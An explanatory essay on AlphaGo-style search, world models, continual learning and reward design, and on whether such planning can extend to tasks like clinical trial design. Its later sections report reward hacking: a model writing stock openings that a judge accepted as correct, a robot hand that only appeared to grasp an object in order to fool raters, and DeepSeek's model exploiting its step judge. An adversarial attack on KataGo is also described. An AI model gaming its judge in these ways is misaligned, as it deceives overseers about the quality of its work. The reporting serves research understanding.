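The first AlphaGo started by learning from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and the rules of Go instead. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner, and it doesn't use the quick simulated games that the first AlphaGo used.

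The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, because it has looked at what follows, so the network can learn from it. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent and the search then spends 60 percent of its visits on that move, training pushes the network's figure from 10 towards 60. The network also learns from the result of each finished game. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimizes

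(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. With a better network, the next search finds better moves, which become the new targets.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence for Silver and Richard Sutton's later argument about the limits of human data, at least where a computer can decide who won.

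AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from millions of searches, but the program still needed to search when it played. After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, reached only 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

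The method worked in other games with few changes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, under the name AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In chess it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate training games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

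### Planning with learned rules

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game during a search to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of the game. An office or a hospital has no such rulebook. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules.

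One network turns what MuZero observes into a list of numbers, its internal state. From that state and a possible action, a second network predicts the next state and any immediate reward. A third network provides the move probabilities and the value that the search needs. The search then runs much as before, with nearly the same selection rule, except that every future position is a prediction. The training only requires these states to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and final results, so they don't have to resemble a board and can leave out details of the screen that don't affect the score.

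MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. But searching longer before each action helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in the Atari games. If the model mispredicts the result of an action, searching further from that result examines situations that would not occur in the game.

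MuZero also learned its rules by playing. During training it could act in the real game, see the result and start again as often as needed. That is not possible with a company's customers, which is why the learned simulators DeepMind is now working on matter so much to Hassabis's plan.

### Why the finished program is still frozen

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AlphaZero and related systems were the best past work on continual learning, and that AlphaGo Zero "learned on top of the knowledge it already had". That is a fair description of the training. AlphaZero kept updating a single network, using only games it played against itself. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues report that the system did not suffer from the catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect.

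Self-play makes forgetting easier to avoid. The program can generate new examples of openings, middle games and endings whenever it needs them, so it has an endless supply of material for replay. The rules also stay the same, so what it learned earlier seldom becomes wrong. An agent in an office has neither advantage, because it can't repeat last month's interactions with customers at will, and next month's customers may want something else.

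AlphaGo stops learning once training ends, and its networks' weights stayed fixed during DeepMind's matches. The search tree grows during a game and contains information that was not in the networks' weights, but the program discards the tree afterwards, much as a chatbot loses the contents of its context window.

Opponents can exploit a program whose weights stay the same in every game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. The attacker was a poor Go player in general, but it had found a weakness. KataGo kept making the same mistake because its weights didn't change, whereas a human champion would become suspicious after several such losses. The attack also weakens the case for AlphaGo's method as a way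 to fix uneven performance, since a superhuman player lost to moves that would not have fooled an amateur.

### Searching for proofs and programs

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain how they adapted AlphaZero to Lean. The board position becomes a list of what remains to be proved, and a move becomes a line of Lean that simplifies a goal or splits it into cases. A language model proposes the lines and estimates how promising the remaining goals are. Lean rejects invalid lines and confirms when the proof is complete.

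AlphaProof faces no opponent, but when it splits a goal into parts, it has to prove all of them, so its search can't follow only the most promising one. It also had little practice material, because mathematicians have written few proofs in Lean. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into many millions of formal ones. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

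Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, earning a score equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest. People first translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and the program then took up to three days to solve some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

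For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept training. It generated many variations on the problem, tried to prove them, and adjusted its weights according to the results before returning to the original. This comes closer than AlphaZero to what Hassabis wants, because the system learns while it works. But this learning is aimed at one problem, and it relies on Lean to check which attempts succeeded.

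AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over computer programs. Gemini models suggest changes to a program, and software runs and scores each new version. The system stores the best versions along with some unusual ones, and includes a selection of them in the prompt for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the previous best general method, Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm applied twice, takes 49. Hassabis calls the discovery AlphaEvolve's Move 37.

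AlphaEvolve resembles AlphaGo less than his essay suggests. It has no value network and doesn't need one, because every candidate is a finished program that a computer can run. AlphaGo needed one to judge unfinished games. This difference is crucial for a plan that takes years, since nobody can run the whole plan to score it.

### Search outside the model and inside it

In the DeepMind paper *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of giving a language model AlphaGo's kind of planning. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on written records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. On chess puzzles, its preferred move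 was legal 99.9 percent of the time. So in chess, the model could replace both the networks and the rules that AlphaGo uses to plan.

In external planning, an ordinary program runs the tree search and calls the model whenever it needs to evaluate a position. Search raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2,923 to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and to 3,209 with 2,000, so most of the gain required 20 times as many simulations. These ratings are approximate, partly because the versions that used search were too slow for the fast games on which the scale is based.

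In internal planning, the model does the search itself by writing it out. In a single response, it lists the moves worth considering, the replies to each and its estimates of the resulting positions, then chooses a move. It learned to do this by training on written search trees. In one example, the model first ranked the wrong move highest, but after looking one step further it found the only winning move, a capture. The more text it could use for the search, the better it played.

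The researchers took their estimates of who was winning from existing game engines, such as Stockfish for chess, whereas AlphaZero had learned its own from the results of its games. A career or a business has no equivalent of Stockfish, and Schultz and colleagues say it remains an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

Deep Think, a mode of Gemini, searches in ordinary language. DeepMind says the mode explores several lines of thought in parallel and compares or combines them before answering. An advanced version reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver, by solving five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, so Lean could not check its steps along the way. The Olympiad's graders marked the finished proofs. Hassabis says the approach was "inspired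 by AlphaGo", which could mean a tree search with a value network or something much looser. DeepMind has not published the method in enough detail to tell.

Giving up the formal checker did not make the results worse, which is encouraging for using such methods outside mathematics. It also suggests that most of the progress between 2024 and 2025 came from better language models rather than better search.

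### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's method on a language model and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 paper on the company's first widely used reasoning model, describes this among the team's failed attempts. The team had the model divide its answers into steps and used a value model to guide a tree search through them. They planned to train both models on the answers the search found, as AlphaGo Zero had trained on its own games, and then repeat the process.

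One obstacle was the number of possible answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go. The team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but it then sometimes got stuck on wrong answers that were better than their neighbors. Size alone can't fully explain the difficulty, though, because nearly all of those answers are gibberish and a language model gives them almost no probability, as AlphaGo's policy network did with most legal moves.

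The value model was the more serious obstacle. AlphaGo improved because its value network kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce this. Judging who is ahead in a game of Go is easier than judging whether half an argument will lead to a correct proof, because the model may later correct a wrong step or get nowhere from a correct one. DeepSeek also found that a model trained against a learned judge of its steps came to exploit the judge's errors.

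What worked was simpler. The model wrote 16 complete answers to each question, and a program checked the final results. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of 16. If four answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, this raised the model's success rate from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

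During training, the model began to write much longer answers in which it checked its steps, went back and tried other approaches. The paper describes the result as better search within the context window. This is close to the internal planning that Schultz and colleagues taught with written search trees, but DeepSeek's model learned it from rewards alone. In this sense, plain reinforcement learning moved search into the model's reasoning.

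The DeepSeek team stressed that their failure did not prove tree search useless, and their figures show where it might help. The finished model solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems in one attempt and 90.0 percent within 64, so a single attempt missed some problems the model could solve. *DeepSearch*, a paper from later in 2025, returned to using tree search during training. It lets the tree branch only once every 256 tokens. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, a path has at most 64 branching points, about as many as in a short game of chess. Branching less often made the search less likely to find correct solutions. The paper reports that a small model trained with search got better results in mathematics than much longer training without search had achieved.

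This evidence supports half of what Hassabis proposed. Reinforcement learning on top of a foundation model works very well, but it depends on that model, since DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models brought no real improvement. However, the reasoning models that have advanced so much since 2025 did not need AlphaGo's tree search to get started, and tree search has not yet been shown to help language models in general as much as it helped in Go.

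### Whether ten thousand agents amount to a search

By 2026, companies could also spend computing power on a hard problem by running many agents on it at once. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A computer checked the proof. The agents' combined working time was about a hundred years.

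On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) reports that a team of agents worked on the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4 and guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems here too.

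As far as is publicly known, neither project used a value network or a selection rule like AlphaGo's. Both were searches in the everyday sense, because the agents tried many things and kept what worked. AlphaGo's search differs in that each simulation changes where the next one goes. If 10,000 agents work alone and the best proof is kept, no attempt guides another, and adding agents mainly adds more chances of success.

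Agents can succeed with far fewer attempts if they share their results. Suppose a proof needs five separate lemmas (intermediate results), and an agent has a 10 percent chance of proving each. An agent working alone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving all five, so there is only about a 10 percent chance that any of 10,000 such agents succeeds. If the agents share each lemma as soon as one of them proves it, the group needs about 50 attempts at individual lemmas on average. A proof checker makes this sharing safe because agents can use it to verify each other's lemmas.

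The example assumes that the agents already know which five lemmas they need. In practice they have to decide which unproved statements are useful enough to try to prove, and a checker can't help with that because it only confirms whether a statement is proved. In AlphaGo, the value network made this kind of judgment. A group of agents could instead make it by discussing which approaches look promising. In the Cohen–Lenstra work, Pagano presumably made some of these judgments.

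The same uncertainty affects the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with the right general approach, they had far less to search through than if they found it themselves. The proof is correct either way, but it is weaker evidence that agents can choose a direction for a long project.

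Using many agents also can't make up for weak ones. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an older model without training in long reasoning, by only 4.1 percentage points, from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. The 2026 results needed a great many agents that could already do a good deal of advanced mathematics.

### The formula of March 2026

Hassabis gives his most specific description of how AGI might be built in his anniversary essay, published three weeks after his talk in New Delhi. He expects AGI to combine Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialized AI tools. In the talk, he had spoken more generally of reinforcement learning and planning on top of a foundation model.

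The recipe follows the design of MuZero fairly closely. Gemini would predict what an action leads to, as MuZero's learned rules do, but for the world in general. The search would compare possible courses of action. Tools would provide answers that Gemini can't give accurately by itself. For example, AlphaFold could provide the structure of a protein. Hassabis adds that the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero when they reason, but he doesn't say which.

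The recipe does not replace the value network, though something would still have to evaluate the results the world model predicts. DeepSeek could not train a good enough value network even for school mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

The recipe doesn't provide continual learning either, unless someone keeps training Gemini on the results of its searches, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

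Hassabis thinks a truly creative system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than only a new strategy for playing it. AlphaGo could learn which moves were good from who won, but there is no similar score for whether a new game is good. People would have to play it, perhaps for years, to find out.

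## Whether planning works outside games and proofs

AlphaGo and AlphaProof could rely on exact rules, a clear result and easy repetition, all of which most work lacks. Repetition was easy because a failed attempt at a game or a formal proof uses only computing time.

A team planning a clinical trial of a new blood pressure drug has to decide which patients to admit, what dose to give, how many people to recruit and how long to follow them. Instead of the rules of Go, a planning system would need a model of how the drug affects different patients, how many will drop out and how regulators will react to the design. It would also need a measure of a trial's quality that doesn't depend on whether the drug worked, because a good trial of a useless drug shows that it is useless. The team can't practice on millions of trials. It may run only one, which will take years, cost a great deal and expose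 patients to risk.

According to IISc, Demis Hassabis told an audience in Bengaluru that AI might cut the average time to discover a drug from ten years to months, or possibly weeks. Trials will be harder to shorten, because finding out whether a drug prevents strokes over three years means following patients for that long.

### Imagining before acting

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his solution is to let a system try out actions in a world model first. In May he told Semafor that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was testing models that would give its cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous situations. In a world model, a car can practice skidding towards a school bus as often as its developers like, which it can't do on a real road. A good enough world model would therefore replace both the rules and the easy repetition that games and proofs provide.

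DeepMind's best-known world model is Genie, which generates video that a user can walk around in. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background, so Genie itself has to predict what happens when someone spills water or bumps into a ball. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 generates frames one after another, at 24 a second, and takes account of up to a minute of earlier detail. Hassabis said in Bengaluru that the public version stopped after a minute because it could not stay coherent for longer. He expected to extend that time over the next four to five years.

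*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 on 27 October, with sound and more realistic physics. Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but longer sessions can still go wrong (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for Google AI Ultra subscribers.

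Doubling the limit took about 15 months. At that rate, it would be more than 20 years before Genie could produce a coherent year. Two versions are too few to establish a trend, but on this estimate nobody seems likely to plan a four-year degree or a clinical trial by generating every frame of it. A year at 24 frames a second has about 757 million frames, and almost none of them matter to the plan. The frames also wouldn't show most of what decides a trial, such as a patient's blood chemistry or a regulator's opinion.

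For complicated events, Genie 4 also uses a Gemini model, which Gangwar says breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene and keeps the steps on track. This improves stories but is a weakness in a planning tool, because if Gemini determines what should happen next, the simulation partly illustrates Gemini's predictions instead of testing them.

### Learning inside a model

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to play Minecraft without practicing in the game. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. The agent first imitated the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, where it could try actions that nobody in the recordings had taken. Finding a diamond in Minecraft requires a series of tools, each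 needed to make the next, and more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29 percent of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Even the lower figure is remarkable for an agent that had never acted in the game before and whose world model took account of less than ten seconds of the past at a time. But although Dreamer 4 did without the rules and repeated practice in the game, success was still easy to recognize, since a diamond is either in the player's inventory or not.

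SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent built on a small Gemini model, also had no clear result to learn from. It receives the screen image of a 3D game and acts through the keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the agent practiced in ASKA, a Viking survival game left out of its earlier training. A separate Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100 against a written list of criteria, and 50 or more counted as success. DeepMind then trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts and repeated the process.

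SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played for several hours. Those scores may be too high, because they came from the same kind of judge that was used to train it. In a second, more convincing experiment, another Gemini model invented training tasks that concentrated on SIMA 2's weak points. When people then directed the retrained agent through the real game, it progressed much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

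The team also had SIMA 2 practice in city scenes generated by Genie 3. The agent improved at nearly all the tasks there, often by 25 points or more, and at most of the tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practiced. Neural networks supplied both the world and the reward, which is close to what Hassabis's proposal would require. But the tasks mostly involved finding something nearby, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The SIMA Team lists very long tasks and the agent's short memory among the unsolved problems.

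Robots act in the real world, so they don't need a model to find out what an action does, but their attempts are slow and can break things. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and measuring out liquids. It worked 20 to 30 percent faster than the earlier baseline, and its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher, depending on the task. The gains in success rate are hard to interpret without the original rates, because a 100 percent increase could mean going from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90.

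In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in the order the line needed. DeepMind reported 96 percent success but not the number of attempts. If that rate applies to each bracket, the robot has about an even chance of placing 17 in a row correctly. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. This planning is useful, but the job doesn't require the robot to compare many imagined futures.

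### How a small error ruins a long plan

Longer plans are harder partly because a world model's errors feed into its later predictions. Suppose a model of a robot arm adds an error of ε at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the total error is

ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If ε is 1 millimeter and L is 1.1, the prediction is off by 16 millimeters after 10 steps and by more than a meter after 50. If L is 0.9, the error never reaches 10 millimeters. Some situations shrink errors this way. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so even a crude model can predict where it will be in a minute. It is much harder to predict where a marble balanced on a ridge will be.

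Engineers usually deal with this through model predictive control, in which the system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step or two, observes the result and plans again. Errors then have little time to grow before the system corrects them. A robot can replan many times a minute, but the trial team may get only one or two chances, at interim analyses where independent experts look at the early results and can recommend stopping.

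Even when it observes the result, the planner still tends to choose plans that its model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is wrong by a random amount, typically about one point. The plan with the highest estimate will seem about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten plans, it will seem about 1.5 points better. So a more thorough search makes the planner overestimate its chosen plan by more, unless the model is very accurate.

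In the 2018 paper that popularized the term "world model", David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game, where it had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from ever firing. In the least random version of the model, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Making the model's predictions more random made the trick unreliable, and an agent trained in this more random model survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

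The same thing could happen in planning the trial. By a common rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a trial needs

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients, where δ is the effect the trial should detect and σ is the usual spread between patients. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the model predicts that the drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points and σ is 15, each group needs 144 patients. If the drug really lowers it by 2.5 points, each group needs 576, and the smaller trial has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect. A planner told to keep costs down would be drawn to the doses and patients for which its model was too optimistic.

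One remedy is to train several models separately and distrust any plan on which they disagree. Statisticians do something similar when they simulate a trial under many assumptions and choose a design that works reasonably well under most of them. This protects the team against uncertainties it knows about, but not against a mistake that all the models share.

### Predicting in outline

Yann LeCun's method for predicting a scene in outline, instead of pixel by pixel, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each image o into a list of numbers z, and a predictor f estimates the next list from the current one and the action a:

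z = E(o),  ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the difference between the predicted list ẑₜ₊₁ and the list the encoder produces from the next real image. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, since the system never has to draw the scene. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that encoding. MuZero also planned with abstract states, but it learned them from rewards, while LeCun's design needs only recordings of what happened.

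The encoder may learn to give every image the same list, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Developers prevent this, for example, by penalizing lists that vary too little.

V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, is the best-known test of the idea on real robots. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In one laboratory, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, while a version that used Nvidia's video generator, Cosmos, took four minutes and never succeeded. This supports LeCun's claim that leaving out detail reduces the computation needed for planning. However, people gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the cup in the gripper, so they had already done the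 longer-range planning.

A world model of this kind is normally frozen after training, like a language model. In November 2026, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reported on a version that keeps learning while it plans, which could help a robot when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. *AdaJEPA* (2026), by Wang, Bounou and colleagues including LeCun, describes the method. The system plans, carries out the first few movements, and compares its prediction with what happened. It then makes one small training step on its five most recent experiences and plans again with the updated model. It needs no reward, because the next image shows how wrong the prediction was. Changing only a few layers adds at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

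Wang and colleagues tested the method in two-dimensional simulations of pushing blocks to a target position and navigating mazes. The gain was largest when training data was scarce. With 1,000 recordings of a single block shape, adaptation raised the success rate from 28.1 to 60.8 percent. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings of that shape reached 43.5 percent. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success rose from 53.3 to 66.0 percent, and to 78.7 percent when the researchers adapted a different layer. Adaptation helped much less when the researchers changed the block's color to red, probably because the model had relied on color to distinguish the block from the marker showing its target position.

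So a little learning during a task can help more than a lot of extra training beforehand. But AdaJEPA starts every attempt from the original model. It avoids forgetting old skills by discarding what it has just learned, so it does not accumulate experience as an employee would.

Adapting the model can also lead to plans that put off necessary corrections. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), a November follow-up that uses AdaJEPA's models, points out that the planner may score a sequence of actions only by where it ends. It can then leave the correction to later actions, which it never carries out because it makes a new plan first. The follow-up's solution is to plan with the original model and use the adapted one only to adjust the next action.

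### Why practice in a simulator is not enough

Wang and colleagues conclude that such models should keep training after release. That brings LeCun closer to Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, whose "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital calls it, implies that no simulator can replace learning in the real world.

Clinical trials are a good example of what they mean. Doctors run them because existing data doesn't show how patients will respond to a new drug. A world model built from that data can't reliably predict the response either, and an agent training in it wouldn't learn about an unknown side effect, however long it practiced. Hassabis partly agrees. He said in Bengaluru that machines would probably need to do active experiments, as graduate students do, to develop a sense of which scientific questions are worth asking.

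Even so, Sutton and Javed go too far in calling synthetic data "a big mistake". In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot to walk entirely in simulation, and it then crossed mud, snow and rubble that the simulator had not included. They had varied the simulated terrain so much that the robot learned to adjust to the ground under it. An agent can learn general skills in a simulator, but it still has to learn whatever the simulator left out once it is in the world. A planner could learn from simulated trials how dropouts weaken a result, but it would need data from this particular trial to learn how many patients will drop out.

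### Rewards when nothing checks the answer

Even a perfect simulator would only show what a plan leads to, and something would still have to judge whether that result is good. People can do this, but they are slow and often disagree. When the SIMA Team needed human judgments of success, it used five raters for each video.

Developers therefore often train a judge, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

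P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the judge's scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer A. Once trained, the judge can score millions of answers without asking anyone, but it learns only what people preferred, which may differ from what would have worked.

Rubrics make the judgment more specific. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A criterion might require the answer to tell the user to call an ambulance. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the share of available points that the answer earns. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model using rubric scores as rewards. On HealthBench, it scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with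 a judge that gave each answer only an overall mark.

A rubric for the trial could cover whether there is a control group and whether the main outcome matters to patients. This would catch many bad designs but would be less useful for choosing between two sound ones, because that choice depends on facts nobody knows yet.

Developers would need fewer judges if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on other tasks. The evidence is mixed. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. In a controlled comparison, a model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning transferred its gains to other subjects much better than one that had imitated written solutions. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, found that training in other fields readily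 improved performance in mathematics, programming and science. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved much only when the model practiced them directly, which they suggested was because pretraining had covered those subjects less well.

That would make planning a trial a fairly hopeful case, because people have published plenty about how to design one. Skills that people seldom write down would be less hopeful. Without training in games, an ordinary Gemini Pro model completed only 7.0 percent of the SIMA Team's tasks, although it was good at mathematics and code. Training for the games also weakened other skills. After reinforcement learning, SIMA 2's mathematics score was 15.4 percent lower than the original model's, and its science score was 19.5 percent lower. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, but they seem larger than that.

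The results from 2026 are no clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's benchmark index but was not as good at Epoch's own office work, which people had to grade.

### When a model learns to please the judge

A learned judge has errors, and training finds them in the same way that a planner finds the errors in a world model. Researchers call this reward hacking: the system gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 by letting one judge stand in for people's real preferences and training a second judge to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to the second judge, the real quality followed

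R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, real quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. The imitation judge's scores keep rising, so someone who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

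*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, describes an extreme case. The researchers were training a model to answer questions, and a second language model judged each answer by comparing it to the correct one. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only stock openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge often marked as correct. In later tests, some judges accepted even a single colon as a correct answer. The researchers largely fixed the fault by training a new judge on thousands of empty openings labeled as wrong.

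That judge was given the right answer. A judge of clinical trial plans would have no right answer to compare them with, and its mistakes would be much harder to notice than the mistake involving the colon. A planner trained on such a judge might learn to justify the number of patients persuasively instead of choosing the right number.

People can be fooled too. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, human raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only seemed to be grasping it. SIMA 2's judge also relies on video, so it could make the same mistake.

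Developers can limit the damage by relying less on the judge. DeepSeek used learned judges of general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use encouraged reward hacking. Developers can also reward measured results, as Sutton and David Silver recommend. Some of the trial's results would take years, but within three months the team would know how many patients had enrolled and how many had left. But a system rewarded for fast enrollment might loosen the entry requirements until the trial no longer tested the drug on the people who need it.
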